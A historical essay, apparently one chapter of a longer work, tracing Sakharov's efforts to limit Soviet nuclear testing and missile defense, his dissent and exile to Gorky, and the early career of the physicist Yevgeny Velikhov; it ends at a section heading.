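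Sakharov's forecast was partly right. Moscow announced the decision on the evening of 30 August, Washington time. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, the White House responded about two hours later with a statement that also recalled Arthur Dean, its negotiator at the test ban talks. Kennedy ordered American underground tests a few days later. Von Hippel reports that the two countries carried out 176 tests in 1961 and 1962, with a total yield of 264 megatons. By Sakharov's rule, these would harm more than 2.6 million people. But the damage to the negotiations was not irreparable, since the two countries signed a treaty within two years.

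### The 50-megaton bomb

After losing the argument, Sakharov went back to Arzamas-16 and led the design of the most powerful bomb ever exploded. Work on the theory began that July. By October he and four colleagues, among them Viktor Adamskii, had written up the design and the calculations for the engineers. They had so little time that they used estimates where they would normally have done the full mathematics. Another theorist, Evsei Rabinovich, suggested that the bomb might not work. Sakharov argued that it would, but asked the engineers for some changes to make success more certain.

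The bomb's full design would have yielded more than 100 megatons. According to sakharov.space, Sakharov halved the yield because the test would keep its scientific value and do much less harm. The bomb exploded on 30 October 1961 about four kilometers above Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. The flash was visible 1,000 kilometers away, and the cloud rose 67 kilometers.

Much of the bomb's energy came from fusion, so it produced little fallout for its size. But by Sakharov's 1958 estimate, the carbon-14 from this one test would harm 330,000 people, as many as he had calculated that year for all tests up to then.

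The American Institute of Physics attributes Sakharov's decision mainly to his trust in Khrushchev, which it considers excessive. Khrushchev had exposed Stalin's crimes, cleared the names of many victims and called for peaceful coexistence with the West. Sakharov could also assume that a head of government knew more than a physicist about foreign policy and negotiating with capitalists. He had stated his opinion, and Khrushchev, who had the authority to decide, had decided against it.

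The biologist Max Perutz took a harsher view in *Patriotic Work*, his review of the *Memoirs*. He describes Sakharov as a "cold-blooded inventor" who was blindly and obsessively absorbed in weapons work. The note to Khrushchev and the halved yield are hard to reconcile with "blindly", but Perutz is more convincing about the absorption. Sakharov called the work a theoretician's paradise, and when Rabinovich gave him a reason to doubt the design, he defended and improved it.

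In March 1962 the state rewarded Sakharov for this with his third Hero of Socialist Labor title. Khrushchev pinned on the star himself and embraced him, so the outburst at dinner had evidently not harmed Sakharov's career.

### The duplicate test of September 1962

By 1962 the Soviet Union had a second center for designing nuclear weapons, Chelyabinsk-70 in the Urals, under Yevgeny Zababakhin. The two centers had separately designed very similar thermonuclear warheads with the same calculated yield. The ministry planned to test both and then choose one. Sakharov saw no point in exploding two nearly identical bombs, which would double the number of victims. According to Time, he feared that fallout from the second test would kill hundreds of thousands of people.

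Sakharov first asked Yefim Slavsky, the minister of Medium Machine Building, to cancel one of the tests, and Slavsky refused. Sakharov then proposed to Zababakhin that Chelyabinsk-70 test its device and that Arzamas-16, Sakharov's own laboratory, give up its test. The Chelyabinsk device exploded on 25 September with the expected yield. It was somewhat heavier than the Arzamas device, which the military considered a serious drawback, and the ministry went ahead with the Arzamas test as well.

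On the eve of that test Sakharov telephoned Slavsky and threatened to resign. "We're not holding you by the throat", Slavsky replied. Sakharov then reached Khrushchev by telephone in Ashkhabad and begged him to intervene. The next day he spoke to one of Khrushchev's close advisers, but the ministry had brought the test forward by several hours and the aircraft had already carried the bomb to its target. Sakharov put his face down on his desk and wept. According to the sakharov.space account, Slavsky had secretly moved the test forward to keep Sakharov from interfering.

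In 1974 Sakharov called the second test technically useless and blamed it on the ministry's bureaucratic interests. But the ministry could have given a technical reason for it. The heavier warhead had just worked, while the lighter one, which the military would presumably prefer, was untested. Under the doctrine that no device could enter service without a test, the ministry had to test the lighter bomb before it could choose it. Sakharov had attacked this doctrine in 1958, and his judgment that the test was needless makes most sense if one rejects the doctrine. He might well have been right, since the two designs were so similar and the heavier one had performed as calculated. But without the test, the ministry would have had to either trust a calculation or accept the heavier warhead.

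This defeat changed Sakharov's view of his position more than the one in 1961 had, although the earlier decision led to far more explosions. At the Kremlin dinner Khrushchev had told him to keep to bombs and leave politics alone, but the duplicate test was a question about bombs. It involved no negotiations with foreigners and, as the American Institute of Physics points out, Sakharov could no longer suppose that the leaders knew something important that he did not. He understood both devices, had offered to sacrifice his own laboratory's interests, and had reached everyone with the power to stop the test, but he still could not prevent it.

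Sakharov called this probably the most terrible lesson of his life: "you can't sit on two chairs at once". He could not keep designing bombs for the state and also expect to protect people from tests he judged unnecessary. He did not carry out his threat to resign, but decided to devote himself to ending the tests that spread radioactivity.

### A ban that left out underground tests

The test ban talks had begun in October 1958 and had stalled over how to detect cheating. An explosion in the air is hard to hide, but a small one underground can look like an earthquake. In an interview with the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (2016), an American official recalled that Washington would accept no plan without on-site inspections to check suspicious seismograph readings.

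After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in a letter to Kennedy of 19 December 1962, but he would allow only two or three, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts. The Americans reduced their demand to seven a year. The Harvard Crimson described the result in the spring of 1963 as a deadlock, with the Soviets refusing to go above three.

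Adamskii, who worked under Sakharov at Arzamas-16, suggested leaving underground tests out of a test ban treaty, and put the idea into a memorandum to Khrushchev. The treaty would ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which caused nearly all the contamination and which other countries could detect from outside the testing country. It would deal with the health danger and avoid the dispute over inspections.

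Sakharov took the idea to Slavsky, who was staying at a government sanatorium outside Moscow. A deputy foreign minister was also staying there and might be able to pass the proposal to the ministry that handled the talks. Slavsky had overruled Sakharov on the duplicate test, but he had less to give up under this plan because his designers could keep testing new weapons underground.

Sakharov dated the visit to 1962 in his 1974 essay, while sakharov.space puts his conversation with Adamskii in the spring of 1963. The date affects how much credit he can claim. If the visit was in 1963, Khrushchev publicly proposed a partial ban within a few months, on 2 July. A 1962 visit would mean that the suggestion had no visible effect for some time, since Khrushchev spent at least another half year haggling over inspections for a complete ban.

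### Sakharov's share in the treaty

The idea of a partial ban was not new to the Soviet leadership. Eisenhower had proposed starting with a ban on atmospheric tests, as Sakharov acknowledged. In early September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to stop atmospheric tests at once. Khrushchev called this a dishonest deal, because the Americans had been preparing to test underground and could keep improving their weapons. According to a United Nations record of the Geneva talks in the late summer of 1962, the American delegate offered two drafts, one for a complete ban, which Washington preferred, and one for a partial ban, which it was also ready to sign. From then on, Khrushchev could have had roughly the 1963 treaty by accepting the partial draft.

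The missile crisis of October 1962 gave Khrushchev a stronger reason to agree to a test ban. Von Hippel credits the sobering effect of the crisis, along with years of worldwide protest against fallout, with helping to end atmospheric testing. In April 1963 the Americans and British proposed sending senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev accepted. On 10 June Kennedy announced the talks and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Both governments wanted an agreement, but disagreement over inspections blocked a complete ban. Khrushchev could have seen without a physicist's advice that a partial ban would avoid this problem.

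Some accounts nevertheless give Sakharov a decisive role. An exhibition page on sakharov.space states that a breakthrough became possible only after he convinced Khrushchev, and the American Institute of Physics credits him with finally persuading the leadership. Neither cites a Soviet document that connects his advice with the decision. Von Hippel also writes that the leadership listened to Sakharov this time, but his source is the *Memoirs*. Sakharov himself made a much more modest claim in 1974, writing that his initiative had possibly been of help.

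Adamskii's *Dear Mr. Krushchev* also describes how he and his colleagues at Arzamas-16, worried about the medical dangers of fallout, tried to persuade Soviet policymakers to accept a ban on all but underground tests. This supports Sakharov's account of what the physicists proposed. It doesn't establish what Khrushchev thought of the proposal, and nobody knows whether he read Adamskii's memorandum.

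The physicists may have helped most with Khrushchev's 1961 objection that the Americans would gain an advantage by testing underground. Soviet weapons designers were best placed to judge that danger, and two of them were recommending the treaty. Their support could have made it easier for Khrushchev to change his mind and for Slavsky's ministry to go along. This is a plausible guess, but no record confirms it. The treaty would probably have come about without Sakharov, since the West was already offering it and the crisis had made Khrushchev more willing to accept.

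The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. None of the three tested in the atmosphere again, though France and China, which did not join the treaty, exploded 31 megatons there by 1980. Sakharov believed that the treaty had saved hundreds of thousands of lives, possibly millions. This is reasonable by his own method, which gives about 1.3 million victims for one more year of testing at the average pace of 1961 and 1962. He also thought that the treaty had reduced the risk of nuclear war, but this is harder to judge because the three powers kept developing weapons through underground tests.

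Sakharov was proud of his contribution and stayed at Arzamas-16. He still believed that his presence there could be decisive in a crisis. But in the autumn of 1963 he also began serious work in pure science, turning to cosmology.

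## 1967 to 1986: Sakharov from secret adviser to exile

After the test ban treaty Sakharov remained deputy scientific director at Arzamas-16 and kept writing to the leadership, but increasingly about matters other than weapons. In February 1966 he and 24 other scientists and cultural figures asked Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev in 1964, not to restore Stalin's reputation. A year later he wrote to Brezhnev on behalf of four young people whom the KGB had arrested for circulating uncensored writing. Slavsky, his minister, told a meeting of physicists that Sakharov was a good scientist but muddleheaded as a politician. Khrushchev had said much the same in 1961, but had presented him with a medal the following year. This time, according to sakharov.space's *The Turning Point*, the ministry removed Sakharov from one of his posts and cut his pay in half.

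### The memorandum on missile defense

Sakharov was already out of favor when he sent the party leadership a secret memorandum on missile defense in July 1967. The Soviet Union had begun building a defense around Moscow, and the United States wanted both countries to give up such systems. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, about a lunch in January 1964 with William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency. Foster told him that both nations could renounce a major missile defense, which would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. In June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case to Alexei Kosygin, the head of the Soviet government, at Glassboro, New Jersey, but Kosygin did not see what was wrong with a country defending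 itself.

Sakharov advised the leaders to accept the American offer because it would benefit the Soviet Union. According to the American Institute of Physics, in *Quantum Cosmology and Personal Responsibility*, he reasoned that peace depended on mutual assured destruction, in which each country could still destroy the other after a first attack. A missile defense, even one built only for protection, would threaten that ability and so start a new race in both defensive and offensive weapons.

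Suppose a country believes 100 of its warheads must get through to deter an attack. If its rival builds a defense that might stop 200, the country will want 300. It cannot know how well the defense works, so it will assume the worst and probably build more than 300. If war comes and the defense fails, the war will be far more destructive than if the defense had never been built.

Sakharov explained the technical side more fully in an essay he published the next year. An attacker could harden warheads against the blast and radiation of defensive explosions, and could add light, cheap decoys that the defense could not tell from real warheads. It could also jam the radars, or overload them by sending many missiles at once. All these measures cost less than the defenses needed to overcome them. The only exception he allowed was a country with a very large economic and technical lead, which might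 build a defense with capacity to spare but would then be tempted to strike first. He did not think either superpower had such a lead.

The memorandum did not reject every kind of missile defense. In *Sakharov's Advice on ABM Defense*, his widow, Bonner (1999), recalled that he would have permitted a limited system, enough to stop one or several missiles fired by an outlaw regime. She raised this while Americans were debating whether to build such a system, and she favored a serious discussion of it. The distinction fits Sakharov's own reasoning, since a defense that can stop only a few missiles leaves a superpower able to retaliate.

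Sakharov enclosed with the memorandum a ten-page article, written as a dialogue with the journalist Ernst Henri, and asked for permission to print it in a Soviet newspaper. He argued that Western scientists "under favorable conditions can curb their 'hawks'", that they had already helped bring about the test ban treaty, and that an open Soviet discussion would help them. The leaders told him the article was "unsuitable for publication".

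Khrushchev had approved an article by Sakharov in 1958 because it embarrassed the United States. The new article would have supported, before Soviet readers, an American proposal that Kosygin had just turned down. Sakharov was still writing as a loyal expert, but he was asking the leaders to let the public read an argument they had not accepted themselves.

### The same argument at Pugwash

Other Soviet scientists had been hearing this argument from Americans since 1964 at the Pugwash conferences. These were named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, first met in July 1957. Participants came by invitation and hoped to pass ideas quietly to their governments. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, also ran a smaller Soviet-American study group on disarmament. The leading figures on the Soviet side were Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Academy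 of Sciences, and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion program.

Doty's group met in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967, five months after Sakharov's memorandum. The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* reproduces the American record. Doty explained that each side overestimated what the other was doing and then overreacted, so that both ended up with more powerful weapons and less security. Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, had once proposed that each country keep only 100 or 200 missiles, but he now said that missile defenses would make forces of this size extremely unsettling. George Rathjens, an American weapons analyst, said that the United States was putting several warheads on each of its new missiles in response to missile defense, and he admitted that this was perhaps an overreaction.

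The Soviet scientists were not convinced. Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer, denied that defenses were to blame for the new warheads and said that improving a country's defenses was perfectly moral. Wiesner and his colleagues thought that a "thin" defense, meant to stop only a few missiles, was much less dangerous than a "thick" one, but Artsimovich replied that the Soviet side made no such distinction. Millionshchikov recalled that when Jack Ruina, another of the Americans, proposed a ban on defenses in 1964, the Soviet scientists had not even thought the idea worth analyzing. Memories of the Second World War were too vivid for them to propose it to their own public.

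They did welcome the Americans' new willingness to limit offensive missiles and defenses together, as the Soviet side had always demanded. Millionshchikov said this made profitable discussion possible, but he thought it too early to take the proposals to his government. He explained that his leaders would examine him like a student, and he did not want to face questions he could not answer.

He may have been more open to the idea than he let on, given who was listening. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies Shchukin as a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission. Another senior commission official, a colonel general from the General Staff and a KGB colonel sat among the observers. Their presence limited what the scientists could say. But it also meant the American argument reached people who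 had a say in Soviet missile defense and could ask questions or take notes, whereas Sakharov had only been able to mail his memorandum and wait.

### What changed Soviet policy on missile defense

In June 1968 the Soviet government agreed to negotiate with the United States. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed the talks until November 1969, and in May 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two defended areas with no more than 100 interceptors in each area. On the same day they signed an interim agreement that froze the number of offensive missile launchers on each side, so the Soviet Union got the link between defensive and offensive limits that its scientists had insisted on in 1967.

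Several writers give the unofficial dialogue some of the credit. Von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989) states that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov helped persuade their government after hearing the American case. Kraft and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020) cites the political scientist Bernd Kubbig, who called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers" for the treaty. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the most detailed study of the Soviet side, also emphasizes their role. But the Moscow record shows that neither Artsimovich nor Millionshchikov had accepted the argument, at least in public, by the end of 1967, only six months before their government agreed to talks.

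Soviet leaders had their own reasons to negotiate. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) attributes the Soviet interest largely to fear that competition in defenses would speed up the race in intercontinental missiles. The American scientists had described this danger, but Soviet planners could see it for themselves once the United States began adding warheads to its missiles. In September 1967 McNamara had also announced an American missile defense, officially against China, so a ban on defenses would now restrain a richer rival as well as the Soviet Union.

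In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) explain that historians find it hard to settle how much Pugwash influenced policy because many documents remain secret and confidential conversations between scientists leave little trace in government files. They think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. That seems about right for missile defense, since Soviet officials had several years to raise objections and hear answers through the dialogue, and learned from it which terms the Americans might accept.

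Sakharov's own influence on the treaty is harder to trace. He had reached its main conclusion five years before his government signed it, but nobody has produced a document that connects his memorandum with the change of policy. Bonner acknowledged that there was no such evidence for Sakharov's later essay either. By the time Moscow agreed to talks in June 1968, the KGB had sent the essay to the leadership, but no foreign newspaper had printed it.

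### "Reflections on Progress"

Sakharov began his essay "Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom" (some translations use "Thoughts" instead of "Reflections") early in 1968, after Soviet leaders had refused to let him discuss missile defense in public. He started with nuclear war, the subject he knew best, and repeated his call for a moratorium on missile defenses. He also wrote about famine, overpopulation, pollution and Stalin's crimes.

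Sakharov's main proposal was convergence. The Soviet Union would become democratic and open, capitalist countries would adopt more of socialism's concern for social justice, and the two systems would grow alike enough to cooperate. Together they could afford a large aid program for poor countries, and they would spend less on arms. He thought the process might take about 30 years. He later called this vision somewhat utopian.

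Sakharov connected these subjects through intellectual freedom. His scientific approach to politics meant studying facts and opposing views without prejudice, which was impossible if officials decided what people could read and discuss. He had seen a small group make decisions about nuclear tests and missile defense in secret and keep even its own experts from arguing in public. He therefore considered freedom of opinion necessary for security, as well as a right. His argument about how governments make mistakes was good, but it gave Brezhnev no reason to expect to stay in power after the reforms.

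Sakharov did not hide what he was doing. A secretary at Arzamas-16 typed the manuscript, and on 1 April he took a copy to Moscow and gave it to the historian Roy Medvedev. Medvedev planned to make a dozen or more carbon copies for samizdat, the private circulation of uncensored writing, and warned that some might end up abroad. Sakharov replied that he had taken this into account. They wrote these remarks to each other in case someone was listening.

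By the end of May the KGB also had a copy. Its chairman, Yuri Andropov, sent the essay to members of the Central Committee and asked Khariton to talk Sakharov into withdrawing it. Khariton was frightened by the essay and tried to persuade him, but Sakharov answered that it expressed his beliefs and that it was too late to withdraw it. Sakharov also sent the essay to Brezhnev.

*Smuggling Samizdat*, by Van Voren and Ostrovsky, describes how Sakharov's essay reached the West. The dissident Andrei Amalrik gave a copy to Karel van het Reve, the Moscow correspondent of the Dutch newspaper *Het Parool*, who shared it with Ray Anderson of *The New York Times*. Van het Reve translated it into Dutch. A traveler carried the first half out of the country, and *Het Parool* printed it on 6 July. The editor could not wait for the rest, so van het Reve spent several hours reading it to Amsterdam over the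 telephone. He was apparently able to do this because the KGB had nobody on duty who understood Dutch. In New York, Anderson's editor thought the essay was a forgery and at first printed only a summary. The newspaper printed the full text on 22 July, and by the end of 1969 publishers in many countries had printed 18 million copies.

Slavsky gave Sakharov a last chance to declare that foreigners had published the essay without his permission and that it did not reflect his views. Sakharov refused. In August 1968 the ministry barred him from secret work, and he never went back to work at Arzamas-16. In May 1969 he accepted a post as a senior researcher at the Academy's Physics Institute, where he had started under Tamm. He believed that nobody expected him to do anything there and that the ministry only wanted to part with him quietly.

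### Fewer signatures

In early 1970 the physicist Valentin Turchin suggested writing to the leaders about the economy, a subject they cared about. He, Sakharov and Medvedev argued that the country was falling behind because it restricted the flow of information. They estimated that American computers had hundreds of times the total power of Soviet ones. Their letter called for gradual democratization under the party's leadership and proposed 14 reforms. According to the Andrei Sakharov Foundation, these included free elections and the release of political prisoners.

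Sakharov and Turchin looked for well-known liberals to sign the letter with them, but none of the major scientists who had readily signed earlier collective letters would sign this one. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the authorities had punished people who signed such appeals with dismissal, blacklisting and expulsion from the party, and Sakharov thought everyone now understood the consequences. The three men sent the letter in March and waited a month for an answer before releasing it. The only reaction Sakharov later discovered was that the KGB had installed microphones in his apartment by April.

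That autumn he helped found the Moscow Human Rights Committee with two younger physicists, Valery Chalidze and Andrei Tverdokhlebov. The small group studied Soviet law and proposed reforms based on the United Nations' declaration of human rights. The committee kept within the law, but by January 1971 the KGB chairman, Andropov, was listing Sakharov in *Note No. 77-A* among the "antisocial elements" who talked to foreign correspondents, together with the writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn and the cellist Mstislav Rostropovich.

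Sakharov appealed privately to the leadership again on 5 March 1971, when he sent Brezhnev a long memorandum on democratization and other questions. He kept it private for more than a year. According to *Sakharov's "Memorandum", June 1972* (A Chronicle of Current Events, 1972), he released it only because Brezhnev had never replied and he felt he had no right to wait any longer.

His interests had also changed. In an interview quoted by the Council of Europe's *Andrei Sakharov and human rights* (2010), he said that he had begun with global problems and turned to concrete, personal ones only later. After years of calculating deaths among people who could not be identified, he stood outside courtrooms in the 1970s to support individual defendants.

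### The academicians' letters

In the summer of 1973 Sakharov told Swedish radio that he now expected little of Soviet socialism. In August he warned foreign reporters in Moscow about détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers. He argued that if the West helped the Soviet economy without asking for more openness, it would strengthen a closed, heavily armed country that its neighbors had reason to fear.

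On 29 August 1973 *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, printed a letter in which 40 members of the Academy accused Sakharov of opposing détente and damaging the good name of Soviet science. The signers included the Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, and several Nobel laureates. Khariton, who had worked with Sakharov for almost 20 years, also signed. So did Alexander Vinogradov, who had helped write the suppressed 1954 warning about hydrogen bombs and had taken part in the Moscow talks of 1967. Artsimovich and Millionshchikov had died earlier in 1973.

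Kapitsa refused to sign. Zeldovich and Ginzburg, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb with Sakharov, did not sign either, though they may not have been asked. The signatures are also weak evidence of what people thought. Khariton, for example, still ran weapons design at Arzamas-16, and if he had refused, he could have lost his post and his colleagues could have lost their protection.

Newspapers attacked Sakharov for about ten days. On 8 September Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, warned Keldysh by telegram that American scientists took part in exchanges with the Soviet Union voluntarily, and that many would stop if the authorities punished Sakharov. The press campaign ended almost at once. Sakharov gave Handler much of the credit, and the timing supports that view. Brezhnev wanted American technology at the time, so Handler could threaten to withhold something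 the Soviet leaders valued.

The Nobel Committee awarded Sakharov the Peace Prize in October 1975. It praised his view that human rights were "the only safe foundation for genuine and enduring international co-operation". Seventy-two members of the Academy signed a protest against the award, almost twice as many as had signed in 1973. The government would not let him travel to Oslo because he knew state secrets, so his second wife, Elena Bonner, accepted the prize for him. On the day of the ceremony he was in Vilnius, where a court was trying his friend, the biologist Sergei Kovalev.

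### Gorky

The authorities had avoided arresting Sakharov for more than a decade. They changed their minds after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 and he called for them to leave. On 22 January 1980 police stopped him on his way to a seminar at the Physics Institute and, without a trial, put him on a plane to Gorky, a city about 400 kilometers east of Moscow that was closed to foreigners. The state took back his medals, a policeman guarded the door of his apartment, and the KGB repeatedly stole the manuscript of his memoirs.

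By this time détente was collapsing anyway. The United States had already answered the invasion of Afghanistan with a grain embargo, so the Soviet government had less to lose by offending American scientists than in 1973.

But the Academy did not expel him. Expulsion required a two-thirds majority in a secret ballot, and the leadership could not be sure of winning. According to a popular story, an official said there was no precedent for expelling an academician, and Kapitsa replied that Hitler's Germany had set one by expelling Einstein from the academy in Berlin. The story exists in several versions, and Einstein resigned before his colleagues could remove him. Still, it shows why many academicians disliked the idea of expulsion. Their rank had protected them under Stalin, and they did not want to make it easier for the state to take it away.

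The Physics Institute kept Sakharov on its staff. Ginzburg, who had headed the theory department since Tamm's death, arranged for physicists to travel to Gorky and discuss their work with him. The visitors could not bring him home or speak for him in public, but they broke his isolation and brought him journals. But in an open letter to Anatoly Aleksandrov, the new president of the Academy, Sakharov complained that the Academy had done nothing to defend him.

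Kapitsa, then 86, wrote to Andropov in November 1980 about Sakharov and Yuri Orlov, a physicist sentenced to a labor camp for documenting human rights abuses. Without defending their opinions, he argued that scientists who make discoveries often cannot accept received opinion, that Lenin had tolerated the dissent of the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, and that years of pressure on Sakharov had achieved nothing. He suggested that it would be simpler to reverse the policy. As in his letters to Stalin, he appealed to the interests of the state, but Sakharov remained in Gorky.

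### Hunger strikes and boycotts

In November 1981 Sakharov and Bonner went on a hunger strike to get an exit visa for Liza Alexeyeva, who wanted to join Bonner's son in the United States. On 4 December Kapitsa wrote to Brezhnev as "a very old man" and asked him to save Sakharov, whom he described as a great scientist with great faults and a difficult character. Foreign scientists and governments were also protesting. The KGB gave way on 8 December, the seventeenth day of the strike. Nobody can say whose appeal mattered most, but the demand was small, and the death of a Nobel laureate would have seriously embarrassed the government.

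Some of Sakharov's friends thought he was risking his life and the whole human rights movement for a family matter. He answered that the authorities were holding Alexeyeva hostage because of his public statements, and that he was responsible for her.

Sakharov began another hunger strike in May 1984, when the authorities charged Bonner with slandering the Soviet system. He demanded that they let her go abroad for treatment of a heart condition. This time officials put him in a hospital, where staff tied him down and fed him by force, and in August a court sentenced Bonner to exile in Gorky too. He threatened to resign from the Academy if its president did not help, and in 1985 he fasted again for most of April to October. Bonner received permission to leave in October, a few weeks before Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, met Ronald Reagan in Geneva. She had heart surgery in the United States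 and spoke there about how the authorities had treated her husband.

American scientists disagreed about how to help Soviet colleagues. In 1975 the Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned for disarmament for 30 years, looked for ways to protest on their behalf without reducing scientific exchange. After Sakharov was exiled, the US National Academy of Sciences suspended joint seminars, and thousands of scientists promised to stay away from the Soviet Union. Others tried to keep his scientific work known. When he could not attend a meeting, *Physics Today* printed the talk he would have given, its editor, Lubkin, later recalled.

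A boycott hurt the Soviet scientists who were most interested in talking to Americans, and it threatened the discussions on nuclear weapons that Sakharov had wanted. FAS had joined a partial boycott, mainly because of his treatment, but in November 1983 it accepted an invitation to Moscow to discuss missile defense. Its delegation also interviewed Bonner there. Going to Moscow was probably more useful than boycotting, since the visitors could raise Sakharov's case with people who had access to the leadership.

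### The letter to Sidney Drell

Sakharov also continued to write about nuclear weapons, though he no longer had secret information. In February 1983 he wrote an open letter to Sidney Drell, a friend and Stanford physicist who advised the American government. *Foreign Affairs* published it that summer as "The Danger of Thermonuclear War".

Sakharov agreed with Drell that a large nuclear war would be collective suicide, and that nuclear weapons made sense only to deter a nuclear attack. NATO planned to use them first if it could not stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with conventional forces. Sakharov did not believe a nuclear war that began this way would stay limited. He wanted the West to spend more on conventional forces instead, even if that lowered its standard of living somewhat.

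He then disagreed with Drell about the MX, a large new American missile with ten warheads. The Soviet Union already had many such missiles in silos, and he thought them especially dangerous. If an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy silo, one missile with ten warheads can destroy five missiles, so in a crisis each side has a reason to fire first. Sakharov wanted both countries to get rid of them, but he expected Soviet leaders to give up theirs only in exchange for something similar. He thought the United States should perhaps spend a few billion dollars on the MX if that was necessary for such an exchange. He also thought the Americans should promise to cancel the missile if the Soviet Union made large reductions that others could verify.

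Sakharov's letter suited almost nobody. Drell and many other advocates of arms control opposed the MX, and Sakharov, a leading dissident, had given its supporters an argument. But he also rejected the first use of nuclear weapons, so those supporters could not comfortably quote the whole letter. In Moscow, four academicians, including the Nobel laureate Alexander Prokhorov, published an article in *Izvestia* that accused him of calling on the United States to arm itself against his own country. Angry letters from Soviet citizens followed.

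His advice had a weakness. A new American missile with ten warheads would also have given the Soviet Union a reason to fire first, and the United States might not have kept its promise to cancel the missile once factories and bases depended on it. In 1967 he had warned against answering a dangerous weapon by building another. He would have replied that the Soviet missiles already existed, and that he had tried for years to persuade his own government by other means.

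### The price of speaking openly

Gorbachev left Sakharov in Gorky for almost two years after taking power. In October 1986 Sakharov wrote to him and offered to stay out of public affairs, except when he could not remain silent. On 15 December electricians unexpectedly installed a telephone in his apartment. Gorbachev called the next day and told him he could return to Moscow. Sakharov thanked him and immediately brought up other political prisoners, one of whom, Anatoly Marchenko, had died in prison a week earlier. Sakharov reached Moscow on 23 December.

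Foreign pressure did not prevent Sakharov's exile or, over nearly seven years, end it by itself. Such pressure worked better for limited demands, such as one person's visa. But it made his case well known enough that Gorbachev, who wanted Western governments and Soviet intellectuals to believe in his reforms, could gain a good deal by releasing him. It may also have kept Sakharov out of a labor camp, where the state sent Orlov and many others who were less famous.

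One can still object that Sakharov gave up his influence on weapons policy when he published "Reflections". The talks on missile defense began 15 months after he lost his clearance, and the Soviet government needed experts who understood the subject. Shchukin, who had argued against the Americans in 1967, joined the Soviet delegation. Sakharov had recommended a moratorium before the talks were in prospect, and he could have been an excellent adviser. After 1968, however, officials had no reason to consult him and were better off not agreeing with him.

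But the influence Sakharov gave up was mostly potential. While he was an insider, the leaders had rejected most of his requests, and the test ban treaty would probably have come about without him. To keep his clearance, he would also have had to stay silent about the prisoners he was trying to free. The break was not final either. Two months after he returned from exile, he told an international forum in Moscow that the Soviet Union should stop making missile cuts depend on limits to SDI.

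## 1978 to 1985: Velikhov's reviews of missile defense and his advice to Soviet leaders

While police guarded Sakharov in Gorky, the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov was giving Soviet leaders much the same advice on missile defense that Sakharov had sent them in 1967. Velikhov was a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, had a security clearance, and meant to keep working inside the system. Before 1983, he argued against Soviet plans for a space-based missile defense. After Ronald Reagan announced the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983, Velikhov argued against copying it.

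### From plasma physics to lasers

Velikhov, born in 1935, studied at Moscow State University and wrote his thesis at the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow. His first paper, on conducting fluids that flow through a magnetic field, later helped explain how matter falls into black holes (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025, *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*).

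He then took up magnetohydrodynamic generators, in which hot, ionized gas, such as rocket exhaust, flows through a magnetic field. The field pushes positive and negative charges in opposite directions, which produces a voltage without a turbine. At 30 Velikhov ran an installation outside Moscow that soon employed several hundred researchers. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who had long advised his government on weapons, was not impressed by a version that used a rocket engine to produce 20 megawatts. He recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) thinking that car batteries could have supplied the same power.

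Velikhov also developed powerful lasers, which did more for his influence. His friend Roald Sagdeev, a plasma physicist who directed the Academy's Space Research Institute, recalled that the lasers quickly brought Velikhov into contact with military-industrial officials. Velikhov became a full member of the Academy in 1974 and its vice president for natural sciences in 1978. He also advised the Central Committee on high-technology weapons. Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Brezhnev as General Secretary in 1982, brought Velikhov into working groups on urgent problems. Velikhov thought very little of the next leader, Konstantin Chernenko, but got him to sign letters to American scientists.

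In Spencer's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, Velikhov said that he had worked on tactical laser weapons, not space weapons. His group had built very powerful lasers and so had "a direct understanding how it works and how it does not work". Officials could dismiss his doubts about beam weapons less easily than a theorist's because he had worked on them, and especially because his own career would probably have gained from a large laser program.

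Velikhov's other specialty, fusion power, gave him foreign contacts. Frank von Hippel, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in the early 1980s, said in *Frank von Hippel Oral History* that fusion was the most open field of physics because nobody expected to make money from it soon. Velikhov spoke good English and had often visited the fusion laboratory at Princeton. He had also inherited positions from two mentors, Artsimovich and Millionshchikov, the leading Soviet participants in the talks with Americans in the 1960s.

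### Soviet beam weapons before SDI

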